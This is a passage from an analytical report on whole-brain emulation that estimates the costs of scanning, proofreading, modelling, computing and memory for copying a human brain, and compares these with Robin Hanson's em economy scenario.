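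Storage looks more manageable. A scan of a human brain at 10 nanometres would have about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels and take up about 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes at the usual two bytes per voxel. Zanichelli and colleagues quote an estimate of 16 × 10²¹ bytes for all the world's digital storage in 2025, so one brain would fill about a seventh of it. However, recent software can shrink electron microscope images by a factor of up to 128 without making the neurons harder to trace. With that much compression, one brain would fit on about $200 million worth of hard disks at 2023 prices.

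### The proofreading bill

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published a study of what it would take to map a mouse brain by electron microscopy. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) gives the study's main figures as $200 million to $300 million for imaging, $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, and up to 17 years of work. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. That is just under three hours for each of 70 million neurons.

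The only direct measurement of proofreading time for human neurons comes from the cubic millimetre of human cortex, where experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people. Even at $10 an hour, the rate that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, this would cost $3 trillion.

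The real total could be several times higher or lower. Most neurons in the sample send fibres out of it, and the proofreaders could follow them only to the edge, so proofreading a complete neuron would take longer. But most neurons in a human brain are small cells in the cerebellum, with simpler shapes than the large cortical neurons that take 40 hours.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a connectome, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm, mapped in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But these are small animals with small neurons, and Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. Even at $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. For the total to be $1 billion, the cost would have to fall another ten-thousandfold, to about one cent per neuron.

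### Reasons for optimism

Such a drop is more plausible than it sounds, because proofreading accounts for most of the cost and software is improving that step fastest. In 2025 a team at Google Research described PATHFINDER, a program that learns from thousands of corrected neurons what a real neuron looks like and rejects joins that would produce an implausible one. The team reported an 84-fold increase in the amount of tissue a proofreader can check in a given time. Schons gives the new rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million at $10 an hour, a hundredth or less of the Wellcome estimate. A human brain would still take about 18 billion hours and cost $180 billion. The result came from unusually clean images, and other laboratories have yet to show that it holds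 for theirs.

E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, uses viruses to give each neuron a random combination of 18 marker proteins, which serves as a barcode. There are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible combinations. If a fibre is lost in a damaged slice, software can find it again on the other side by its barcode. In the first test, on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. E11 Bio's *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) predicted that the method would make a mouse connectome possible within five years at a hundredth of the present cost. Mapping a whole mouse brain would mean increasing the volume about 50,000-fold.

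Only living neurons can make the marker proteins used as barcodes, so doctors would have to infect nearly every neuron in a living person's brain with a modified virus before the scan. The best virus that can be injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells, and a person who had already died could not be barcoded. Tracing software such as PATHFINDER needs no preparation of the living brain, so it is more likely to matter for human scans.

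X-rays could eventually replace much of the cutting. Scientists at a group of synchrotrons (particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays) in Asia and Australia plan to image an entire dead human brain in slabs 2 to 3 millimetres thick. They have reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, which would take a little over two years for a whole brain. At 300 nanometres, though, the resolution is too coarse to show how neurons connect. Swelling the tissue first might make the connections visible, but it would also multiply the volume to scan.

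Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 review, once found the whole idea absurd but now thinks a first mouse connectome could cost a few hundred million dollars. Scaling up by a thousand, he gets roughly $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that. Collins and colleagues think expansion microscopy might make a human connectome feasible in 25 to 50 years, though they call this highly uncertain. They don't expect one from electron microscopy for a very long time. These are informed guesses by people who would like to see it happen. The measured speeds and prices don't rule them out, provided that proofreading becomes almost fully automatic and the faster expansion methods work.

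A cost of $100 billion would not necessarily defeat Hanson's argument, because it can be spread across copies, like the cost of training in his wage formula. It comes to $100,000 per em for a million ems and $1,000 per em for a hundred million. The larger risk is that somebody has to spend the money before knowing whether the scan recorded the right things. If the model later turns out to need a protein that nobody stained for, there may be no intact tissue left to test for it.

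## Can a brain scan be turned into a working mind?

A finished scan would show where every synapse in a brain is, but a computer can't simulate the brain from locations alone. For each synapse, the program also needs a strength and a sign (whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron). For each neuron, it needs the relation between incoming signals and outgoing pulses, which differs from one cell type to another. For the em to form lasting memories, the program also needs rules for how activity changes the synapses.

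Modellers can infer some of this from the tissue. In mouse cortex, for instance, larger synapses are reliably stronger. Other information doesn't appear in the wiring at all. One team used light to stimulate neurons in worms' heads and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often spread in ways that the wiring diagram didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they share no synapse with.

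Researchers could record a living brain and adjust the model until it matches, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The most complete recordings cover about 80 per cent of neurons in young zebrafish and about half in worms. In mice, the largest recording covers about a million neurons, or between 1 and 2 per cent of the brain, measured twice a second, which is too slow to catch individual pulses. They consider a complete recording of a human brain permanently out of reach. Most of an em's settings would therefore have to come from dead tissue, supplemented by any general rules researchers can learn from animals.

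### Two models that fit the same recording

Even a good recording may not determine the settings. Take two neurons, A and B, with a synapse from A to B. In a very simple model, B fires at the rate

b = g(wa + e)

where a is A's firing rate, w is the strength of the synapse, e is any input that B receives from elsewhere, and g is B's excitability, or how strongly it responds to a given input. Suppose an experimenter records both neurons while e is zero and finds that B always fires twice as fast as A. She then knows that g times w is 2, but not what either of them is.

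| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse strength (w) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Excitability (g) | 1 | 4 |
| B's rate when A fires 10 times a second | 20 | 20 |
| B's rate when A fires 30 times a second | 60 | 60 |
| B's rate when A fires 10 times a second and B receives 5 units of extra input | 25 | 40 |
| B's rate when A fires 10 times a second, after learning has added 0.5 to w | 25 | 40 |

The two models will agree however long she records under the same conditions. They will differ when something else excites B or when the synapse changes through learning. A real cortical neuron has thousands of inputs, so far more combinations of settings can fit the same data.

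The experimenter could tell the models apart by stimulating B directly, so Zanichelli and colleagues want much more use of optogenetics, in which researchers modify neurons genetically so that light can switch them on or off. Nobody can do this neuron by neuron in a living person. A scan would help only if somebody had also recorded the pair. Then, if the size of the synapse showed that w is 2, g would have to be 1. Without a recording, modellers would have to work out g from the channels in B's membrane, which electron microscopes don't show.

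### Why there is still no convincing digital worm

Sceptics often complain that researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986 and still can't produce a convincing digital worm (Schons, 2025, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*).

The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011 to simulate a whole worm, from the ion channels in its neurons to the mechanics of its body. Its members knew how the worm's neurons were wired, but they had measurements for only a few of the ion channels, so they estimated the rest from related channels in other species. Their virtual worm can crawl, but it can't react to what it meets because the model sends signals from neurons to muscles and none from the senses back to the neurons.

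BAAIWorm, published by a Chinese team in 2024, adds the missing feedback. It models 136 of the worm's 300 or so neurons, each divided into tiny compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm senses a chemical and zigzags towards it, much as a real worm does. When the team deleted the synapses or the neurons' branches, forward movement broke down, so the modelled circuit contributes to the behaviour. But the team checked only five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the others according to their function. It then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings of real worms, and many wrong settings could produce a similar match, as the two-neuron example shows. BAAIWorm also can't learn, whereas real worms learn which smells go with food.

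Another team left out the biology and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best network could predict a worm's brain activity about 20 seconds ahead. If accuracy kept improving with more data as it did in the study, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

There are fair excuses for the slow progress on emulating the worm, but a human brain would be harder in most of the same respects. Researchers had the worm's wiring diagram long before they had the tools to measure anything else, and they first controlled its neurons with light only in 2005. Schons adds that the modelling projects have had little money. The worm is also an awkward test case, since most of its neurons don't seem to fire pulses and much of its signalling bypasses synapses. However, biologists can breed thousands of nearly identical worms and pool the measurements,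 which they couldn't do for a human brain because only one brain contains a particular person's memories.

The Carboncopies Foundation, a charity that promotes whole-brain emulation, acknowledges in its newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), that there is no validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

### How far wiring goes in the fruit fly

The most encouraging result comes from the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, taken directly from the female fly's connectome. Each neuron is a single point whose voltage rises with excitatory input, falls with inhibitory input and otherwise leaks back to its resting value. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

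wᵢⱼ = W × sᵢ × nᵢⱼ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses between them, sᵢ is +1 if neuron i is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory, and W is the same for every synapse in the brain.

W was the only value the team had to fit. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, one motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming. In the model, a little-understood group of taste neurons also inhibited feeding, and the team's experiments supported this.

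This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and good evidence that a connectome contains a lot of usable information. But the tests mostly concerned which neurons drive or block two fairly simple behaviours. The model leaves out gap junctions (direct electrical connections between neurons) and treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory signals. Its synapses never change, and it is silent until stimulated. A real brain is always active, and hunger or recent experience changes how it responds to the same stimulus. Shiu also co-wrote the review by Zanichelli and colleagues, so the review's favourable account of his model is not independent.

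Another fly model shows how modellers might fill in missing values without recording every neuron. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues reconstructed about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system from partial connectomes. They fitted the properties of each cell type and the strength of each type of connection by training the network to detect motion in film clips. The trained model reproduced responses that other laboratories had already measured in real neurons, including a preference for motion in particular directions. The model did much worse when the team gave synapses the wrong signs or altered the wiring.

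The method works because the modellers knew what task the circuit performs. It is hard to see what the equivalent task would be for the neurons that store a lawyer's knowledge of her clients. The method also gives all cells of a type the same values, which may be good enough for a fly's eye but would erase differences that matter in an individual's memory.

Other groups have built virtual bodies for flies. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments and can walk, groom itself and follow a scent while avoiding obstacles. A newer body can also fly. These animations look very lifelike, but the movements come largely from controllers that engineers designed or trained to imitate real flies. In 2026 Eon Systems, a company Shiu is involved with, presented a virtual fly that joined his brain model to a simulated body. A realistic walk is weak evidence of emulation if a separate controller produces the steps.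 A better test would be to scramble the connectome. If the fly still behaved normally, the copied brain was contributing very little.

### Predicting a brain without copying it

Zebrafish researchers have gone furthest in creating a fair way to compare predictions of brain activity. Their benchmark, ZAPBench, contains two hours of recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in one young fish as it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other stimuli. Models receive ten seconds of activity and must predict the next thirty. So far, they do reasonably well over short periods and much less well over longer ones. One team also trained its model on two other fish, which didn't help, but a single attempt is weak evidence.

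Researchers are now mapping the connectome of the same fish, which will let them test whether adding the wiring improves the predictions, and by how much. There is already a hint that it will. A model of about 3,000 brainstem neurons, with connections taken from one fish, correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. This shows that wiring can reveal how a species' circuits work, but not yet that it can reveal how individual fish differ.

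For mice, the best predictions come from a neural network that does not copy the brain's wiring. It was trained on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex, made while mice watched films, and it can predict how the neurons will respond to new films. Its central part, trained on eight mice, also works for a new mouse after researchers retrain the parts that connect it to that animal's eyes and neurons. In the report's terms, this is a simulation. It might be very useful to neuroscientists, but nobody has shown that it can predict what a mouse will do next, let alone what the mouse remembers.

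The Allen Institute in Seattle took the opposite approach and built a model of part of the mouse visual cortex from anatomical and physiological data. The model has about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. Its builders adjusted the connections until the neurons fired at realistic rates, and other laboratories later confirmed some of its predictions about how the cortex is wired. But a follow-up study in 2023 found that the model produced the wrong pattern of electrical currents across the layers of cortex. To correct it, the researchers had to change the strength of some connections and add feedback from other areas. As in the two-neuron example, settings that matched one kind of recording failed to match another.

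### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram started in Switzerland in 2005, was far more ambitious. In a 2009 talk, he said a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union adopted related goals in the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade.

Neither project had a mammalian connectome. Blue Brain's largest recent model covers part of a rat's cortex and has 14.2 billion synapses and 4.2 million neurons, about 2 per cent of the neurons in a rat's brain. Its builders placed 60 types of neuron at realistic densities, put synapses where the branches of two cells came close together, and removed enough to match the numbers seen in real tissue. The model reproduced some laboratory results, including responses to moving whiskers. But its wiring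 is at best typical of rats, and the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac has criticised the project for offering statistically plausible connectomes in place of measured ones.

In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter attacking the aims and management of the Human Brain Project. The project then shifted its focus from simulating a brain to shared data and software. It ended in 2023, having produced a research platform called EBRAINS but no simulated human brain. Given what Markram had promised, Schons is generous in saying that Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, though several of its original goals proved harder than expected.

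The failure doesn't refute Hanson's route, which starts with a scan of one real brain, but it does suggest that size and computing power are of little use without the right data. A team in China has since run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses. They estimated its connections from MRI scans of living people, in which each voxel is three millimetres wide, and adjusted it to match brain activity measured by functional MRI. Its activity had a correlation of 0.75 with the real measurements across the cortex. Since each voxel contains a huge number of neurons, a model can match their average activity without having any individual neuron's connections right.

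### Checking a model when nobody knows the answer

These teams each chose their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. One proposal is an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if its behaviour in new surroundings is indistinguishable from a real animal's. This would be a sensible standard for an employer, but the virtual animal might pass for the wrong reasons and fail later.

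The Carboncopies Foundation wants to test the methods on artificial brains. It generates a virtual piece of brain whose every setting it knows, produces the scans and recordings a laboratory would get from it, and asks contestants to reconstruct the original. Because the original is known, contestants can find out where their methods go wrong. But an artificial brain contains only the mechanisms its makers thought to include, so a method that works on it could still miss something essential in real tissue.

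### Learning

Learning is a separate problem, because a model that responds correctly at first can still change in the wrong way later. Most of the models above keep their synapses fixed. Blue Brain's synapses do change, but the changes fade quickly. A human em built this way would be like Henry Molaison, an American patient who could form almost no lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953.

Such an em would still be useful for short tasks. Its owner could restart it from the same trained state for each one, and many of the copies in Hanson's economy exist only for one task. But it could not get to know a client or keep up with changes in the law, so it could not have most of the careers he describes.

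Modellers do have equations for learning. The best known adjusts a synapse according to the time between a pulse in neuron A and a pulse in neuron B. If B fires a time t after A, the synapse changes by

Δw = +P e^(−t/τ)

and if B fires a time t before A, it changes by

Δw = −D e^(−t/τ)

where P and D set the size of the change and τ is typically a few tens of milliseconds. In other words, the synapse grows stronger if A seems to have helped B to fire and weaker if A fired too late. The rule fits many experiments with isolated pairs of pulses but fails when neurons fire in bursts or at different frequencies. More elaborate versions take account of several pulses at once, or of the calcium that flows into the cell. They still say little about the slower processes by which a cell makes new proteins, grows new synapses and removes old ones over hours, days or weeks.

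The processes that change synapses are hard to measure. A scan detailed enough to show the relevant molecules destroys the brain, so it captures each synapse only once. Microscopes can follow some labelled synapses in a living mouse for weeks, but they show few of the molecules that determine how those synapses change. Researchers can measure more in slices of tissue, but the stimulation patterns they use may be quite unlike those in a working brain.

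### What a small error could do

An error in a learning rule can grow because the rule is applied to its own results. Suppose that strengthening and weakening should cancel out for a typical synapse, but in the model its strength grows by 0.1 per cent each day. After a year the synapse is about 1.44 times as strong as it should be (1.001³⁶⁵), and after three years it is about three times as strong. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would reach that threefold error in 26 hours. Averaging over many synapses would not help, because the error is systematic.

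Besides adjusting their channels, real neurons resist this kind of drift by weakening all their incoming synapses when they have been firing too much. An em would need accurate versions of both safeguards. Too much excitation relative to inhibition would probably cause something like an epileptic seizure, and too little would make the em unresponsive.

Smaller errors might produce a working mind that differs from the original person's. Sleep loss and sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and antidepressants can alter how people respond emotionally. An em with slightly wrong rules might start out with the lawyer's memories and manner but gradually become more anxious, more forgetful or less interested in her work. Its makers might not notice these changes in a short test.

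However, an em doesn't have to develop as the original person would have. Hanson's argument requires only that it stay sane and learn about as well as a competent human, which many slightly different learning rules might allow. People who take medication for decades may also develop differently than they would have without it, yet they often hold demanding jobs. Engineers could also save a copy of the em before each year's work and go back to it if the em deteriorated, losing whatever it had learned since.

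### Would the scan contain the memories?

If the scan misses whatever stores long-term memories, the emulation will lack them, even if its learning rules are good. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the connections between neurons and the strengths of its synapses. The respondents did not agree on which physical features, or what scale of detail, would be needed to recover a memory. They gave a median probability of about 40 per cent that someone could in principle extract memories from a static map of a preserved brain.

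Their answers are informed guesses, because no one has ever done it. Zeleznikow-Johnston has also argued publicly for preserving people's brains, which may have affected how the survey framed the issue. Even so, 40 per cent is much higher than one would expect if neuroscientists generally thought the idea absurd, though it is low enough to make this one of the argument's weaker premises.

The Carboncopies Foundation and the Brain Preservation Foundation support a $100,000 prize for the first team to decode a non-trivial memory, or another learned ability, using only a static map of synapses. As of December 2025, nobody had won it, though the organisers had given smaller awards for progress and were still discussing what should count as "non-trivial".

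Decoding a memory requires knowledge that emulation doesn't, since an em's makers wouldn't need to know which synapses hold the memory of a particular court case. But a successful decoding would show that the information survives preservation and scanning, which is currently an assumption.

### Solving the rules once

Optimists have a good reply to the worry about learning. If researchers established how each type of neuron changes in response to its inputs, they could use the same rules in every em, because people have largely the same types of neuron and the same molecular machinery. People's minds differ mostly because that machinery has worked on different experiences. Researchers could do much of this work on animals and on human neurons grown in dishes, without scanning anyone.

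The reply is mostly right, but the rules would not be identical for everyone. Genetic differences affect the proteins involved, which is one reason the same drug helps one person and harms another, so the makers might have to adjust the rules to each person's genome. More importantly, a rule describes how a synapse changes from its present state, so the scan would still have to record that state for every synapse, including any molecules that affect what the synapse does next. Solving the rules once would save a lot of work on each em, but it would not make the scan simpler.

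Zanichelli and colleagues hope to apply what researchers learn from emulating small animals to mammals. An Allen Institute article in May 2026 gave an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of a fly and a young zebrafish. One of the review's authors works at the institute, so the forecast is not independent. Success with the zebrafish would teach researchers rather little about human learning, because zebrafish form few memories at the age when their brain activity is usually recorded. Mice learn complicated tasks and remember them for months, but no foreseeable technology can record every neuron in a mouse brain. Mice would therefore be the first animals for which modellers had to infer most of the brain's behaviour from a scan, as they would for a person.

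## What would it cost to run an em, and how fast could it think?

Somebody has to pay for the computer that runs an em. This cost is h in Hanson's wage formula, and an em's wage can't fall below it. The 2008 roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), depending on the level of detail.

### Counting the operations

For any chosen level of detail, the sum is

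FLOP/s = (N × a + S × b) × r

where N is the number of neurons, a the operations it takes to update one neuron, S the number of synapses, b the operations it takes to update one synapse, and r the number of updates per second.

Zanichelli and colleagues work through two cases. In the simple one, each neuron is a single point with one voltage, as in the fly model, and each synapse passes on a current that rises and fades after a pulse. In the detailed one, each neuron has five compartments with ion channels, and each synapse also weakens or strengthens for a moment with use. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, or 2,000 per neuron. With 10,000 updates a second, the detailed case comes to:

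- neurons: 86 billion × 345 operations × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- synapses: 170 trillion × 8 operations × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The synapses account for 98 per cent of the total, so simplifying the neurons saves very little. Even if each synapse took only one operation per update, the synapses alone would need 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a machine like Colossus, which xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, could handle the detailed case. Its theoretical peak is about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but that peak applies to multiplying large tables of numbers, which is what language models mostly do. On the irregular arithmetic of a brain model, an H100 performs about 67 trillion operations a second, or 130 trillion at lower precision. At those speeds, Colossus would supply between half and nearly all of the required computation.

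Neither case includes long-term learning, neuromodulators or glia. Even the detailed case therefore describes an em that could not form lasting memories, and it is less detailed than an em probably needs to be.

### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

A program that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second also has to fetch every synapse's data from memory that often. At 16 bytes per synapse, that is 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes a second, so reading the data would take 9 million chips, while the arithmetic would take only about 200,000.

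The remedy is to update a synapse only when a pulse reaches it. Between pulses, each quantity x that describes the synapse fades towards its resting value in a predictable way,

x(t) = x(0) e^(−t/τ)

so the program can leave the synapse alone and work out its present state when the next pulse arrives. One such update takes about 100 operations. If neurons fire once a second on average, each synapse needs 100 operations a second and not 80,000. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to reduce the total by several orders of magnitude, but on their own figures it can't fall by more than a factor of about 46, because the neurons still need constant updating.

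This solves most of the traffic problem, but storage is still a problem. An idle synapse needs no arithmetic, but it still has to be kept in memory. A reasonable guess is 20 bytes per synapse, including the extra numbers that long-term learning requires, or about 3.5 million gigabytes for the whole brain. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one em would need roughly 40,000 chips. If it worked just as well without the weakest half of its synapses, it would need about 20,000, and if it could lose 70 per cent of them, about 10,000.

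At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, running an em would cost $40,000 an hour using the middle figure, with a range of $20,000 to $80,000. An em that ran only for 2,000 working hours a year would cost $80 million a year, compared with the $10,000 assumed in the wage example at the start of the report.

| Input | Value | How well known |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | Measured in a few brains |
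| Synapses | 170 trillion | Extrapolated from small samples; other estimates run from 100 to 1,000 trillion |
| Average firing rate | 1 pulse a second | Rough; cortical neurons average 1 to 5 |
| Detail per neuron | Five compartments | Guess |
| Memory per synapse | 20 bytes | Guess |
| Synapses an em can do without | Half | Guess that nobody has tested |
| Memory per chip | 80 gigabytes | Known |
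| Rental price | $2 per chip-hour | Market price, which changes |

The guess about discarding synapses deserves the most skepticism, because it halves the estimated cost and some weak synapses may hold memories. Newer chips have more memory than the H100, so an em would need fewer, but each costs more to rent.

### The largest simulations so far

Human-scale simulations so far have been much more expensive than this estimate and much less detailed. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes the Chinese model of 86 billion neurons fitted to MRI scans. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors, and a second of brain time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is the team's slowest result. At $2 per chip-hour, an hour of brain time would cost between $1.8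 million and $3.3 million, even though the model used simple neurons and had little more than a quarter of a real brain's synapses. Lower firing rates or better chips would reduce the cost.

In the largest run since then, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026, *CerebroSim*) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They report how well the program scales, but not how long it takes to simulate a second of brain time. The program sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of those nodes' peak. The rest went unused largely because the processors were waiting for data. The messages between them averaged 357 bytes, but network links reach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes.

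Feng and colleagues also cut memory use to about a fifth by generating the synapses from a random-number seed whenever the program needs them, instead of storing them. This works because the model's connections were random. An em would have to store its synapses, because the connections in a person's brain aren't random.

Simulations with detailed neurons are far smaller. The largest one Feng and colleagues cite used nearly 146,000 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate 9 million neurons of mouse cortex, about a ten-thousandth of the number in a human brain.

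### Could an em think a thousand times faster?

Hanson told Klein that ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. A model that advances in 100-microsecond steps must compute each step within 100 microseconds to run at human speed, or within 100/N microseconds to run at N times human speed. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes about 11 microseconds.

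| Speed | Time per step | What that allows |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 microseconds | Arithmetic and communication both fit |
| 5 times | 20 microseconds | Arithmetic fits, with 9 microseconds left for communication |
| 10 times | 10 microseconds | Too short for the arithmetic alone |
| 100 times | 1 microsecond | About the time LineShine takes to send one message over a single link |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 microseconds | Light travels 20 metres in optical fibre |

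This machine could therefore run an em at up to about five times human speed, and memory traffic could lower that limit. If each pulse that reaches a synapse moves 64 bytes, an em with half its synapses moves about 5 × 10¹⁵ bytes a second at human speed. The 20,000 chips can read 6 × 10¹⁶ bytes a second in ideal conditions, but they typically reach only 10 to 30 per cent of that when requests are scattered across memory. On these figures, the em would run at between one and three times human speed.

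Adding chips to a simulation gives each chip fewer neurons to update but more messages to exchange, so it can make the simulation slower. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports running a standard model of a small patch of cortex, with 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses, at 22.7 times real time on four Graphcore chips. With eight chips, the best speed fell to 15.6 times real time. The four-chip result is the record for this model, but it is only slightly above the 20 times another team reached in 2023, and modellers hope for 100.

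The Graphcore chips are fast because their memory sits right beside each processing core. This kind of memory takes up a lot of space, so each chip holds less than one gigabyte. Emulating a human brain would take about 2.3 million of these chips, based on the number of synapses.

The speed of light doesn't rule out Hanson's figure. Suppose a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel between distant parts of a brain. At 1,000 times human speed, the computer has 10 microseconds to deliver it, enough time for light to travel 2 kilometres through fibre. Neighbouring neurons are harder to simulate at this speed because they can affect each other within a tenth of a millisecond. They would have to be on the same chip or adjacent ones, with much faster links than today's, and each chip would have to do far less work per step. This would require a purpose-built machine, which nobody has built.

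Hanson also assumes that doubling an em's speed doubles its cost. That isn't true when memory determines how many chips an em needs, because the em has to rent all 20,000 however slowly it thinks. If the memory traffic allowed, running it at five times human speed would add nothing to the rent and would cut the price of an hour's work to $8,000.

Ems could take over most mental work without thinking any faster than people. But Hanson describes ems having careers of perhaps a century in an era that lasts only a year or two, which would be impossible at human speed.

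### Grounds for a much lower figure

In 2020, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the evidence and gave a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for matching what the brain does. Eight H100s could supply that for $16 an hour. However, his estimate is for performing the brain's tasks with the right software, which need not copy anyone's neurons. Eight H100s also hold only 640 gigabytes, so the em's data would have to shrink more than 5,000-fold to fit. His estimate suggests that brains do a lot of work an employer wouldn't need, but it provides no way to leave that work out of a particular person's em.

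Engineers could try training a smaller neural network to imitate the em, a process called distillation. If they could record the em's simulated neurons region by region, they would have far more training data than its words and actions alone would provide. Imitating the next few seconds of its behaviour might be fairly cheap. Imitating how its beliefs and skills would change over months is much harder, because the full em may have to live through those months to provide the examples. At $40,000 an hour, a year of its experience would cost $350 million. That would be affordable if the cost were split among a million copies, but nobody knows how much smaller the network could be.

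A distilled network would be a simulation under the definitions used here, and like other simulations it would be weak in unfamiliar cases. It would be debatable whether its wages counted towards the dominance of ems.

Ems might also run on chips designed to work like neurons. Intel's Hala Point system has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, so matching a human brain would take 75 such systems for the neurons but about 1,300 for the synapses. Some of these chips save energy by building a simplified neuron into the hardware, which is risky while nobody knows how much simplification an em can tolerate. Schöfmann and colleagues point out that Intel's Loihi chip restricts how neurons can behave and how precisely it stores synapse strengths. BrainScaleS-2, another brain-like chip, has so few synapses that their patch of cortex would need more than 2,000 of the chips.

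Energy is another constraint. The Graphcore chips used about 13 billionths of a joule each time a pulse reached a synapse. At that rate, 170 trillion synapses each receiving one pulse a second would use 2.2 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a real brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $220 an hour, not counting the chips.

### How long until an em is affordable?

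A senior professional might cost an employer $200 an hour, and many workers cost $20. The price has to halve about 7.6 times (log₂ 200) to fall from $40,000 to $200, and about 11 times to reach $20. How long this takes depends on which part of the computer determines the price.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has grown 3-fold, the speed of reading memory 1.6-fold, and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. They also compare Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 with the American supercomputer El Capitan in 2024. Arithmetic speed rose about 42,400-fold between the two, but memory capacity rose only 540-fold, or a doubling every 2.2 years. The table treats these trends as falls in price, which is roughly right only if leading machines keep costing about the same.

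| What sets the price | Time per halving | Years to $200 an hour | Years to $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.3 years | 10 | 14 |
| Memory capacity | 2.2 years | 17 | 24 |
| Speed of reading memory | 2.9 years | 23 | 32 |
| Links between chips | 4.1 years | 31 | 45 |

Memory capacity is the constraint in the estimate above, so on these trends an em would match the senior professional's price in about 2043 and the $20 worker's in about 2050. Every tenfold error in the starting cost moves those dates by about seven years. If modelling the brain's chemistry made an em ten times larger, the dates would be 2050 and 2057. An em could already compete with the professional on price if distillation made it a thousand times smaller.

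Chip supply is also an obstacle. The forecasting scenario AI 2027 projected that the world's AI chips would be equivalent to about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. Together, they could run 2,000 ems. After the cost halved 11 times, the same spending would pay for about 4 million ems, which would still be a small workforce by world standards unless they ran much faster than people.

Even so, hardware may not be what holds ems back. AI companies are already paying for better chips, and the summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier to better brain models. Collins and colleagues thought a human connectome might take another 25 to 50 years. If the memory trend continues, an hour of an em's work would cost less than $20 by then. The first working em would therefore be cheap enough to copy immediately, and the change could come as suddenly as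 Hanson expects.

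## Can the useful parts of a mind be separated from the distracting ones?

An hour of an em's time at $20 is a bargain only if the em spends that hour working. Human lawyers daydream, bear grudges, worry about their children and fall for colleagues, and an accurate copy of a lawyer will do the same. An employer would presumably like to keep her legal skill and delete the rest. Some critics of the em scenario think that nobody could, and their objection runs roughly like this:

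1. An accurate em has the distractions of the person it copies as well as the skills.
2. In a brain, skills and distractions depend on the same machinery.
3. Removing a distraction therefore damages skills that the employer wants.
4. So the employer gets a whole person, daydreams and grudges included, or nothing useful.

### What follows if minds come whole

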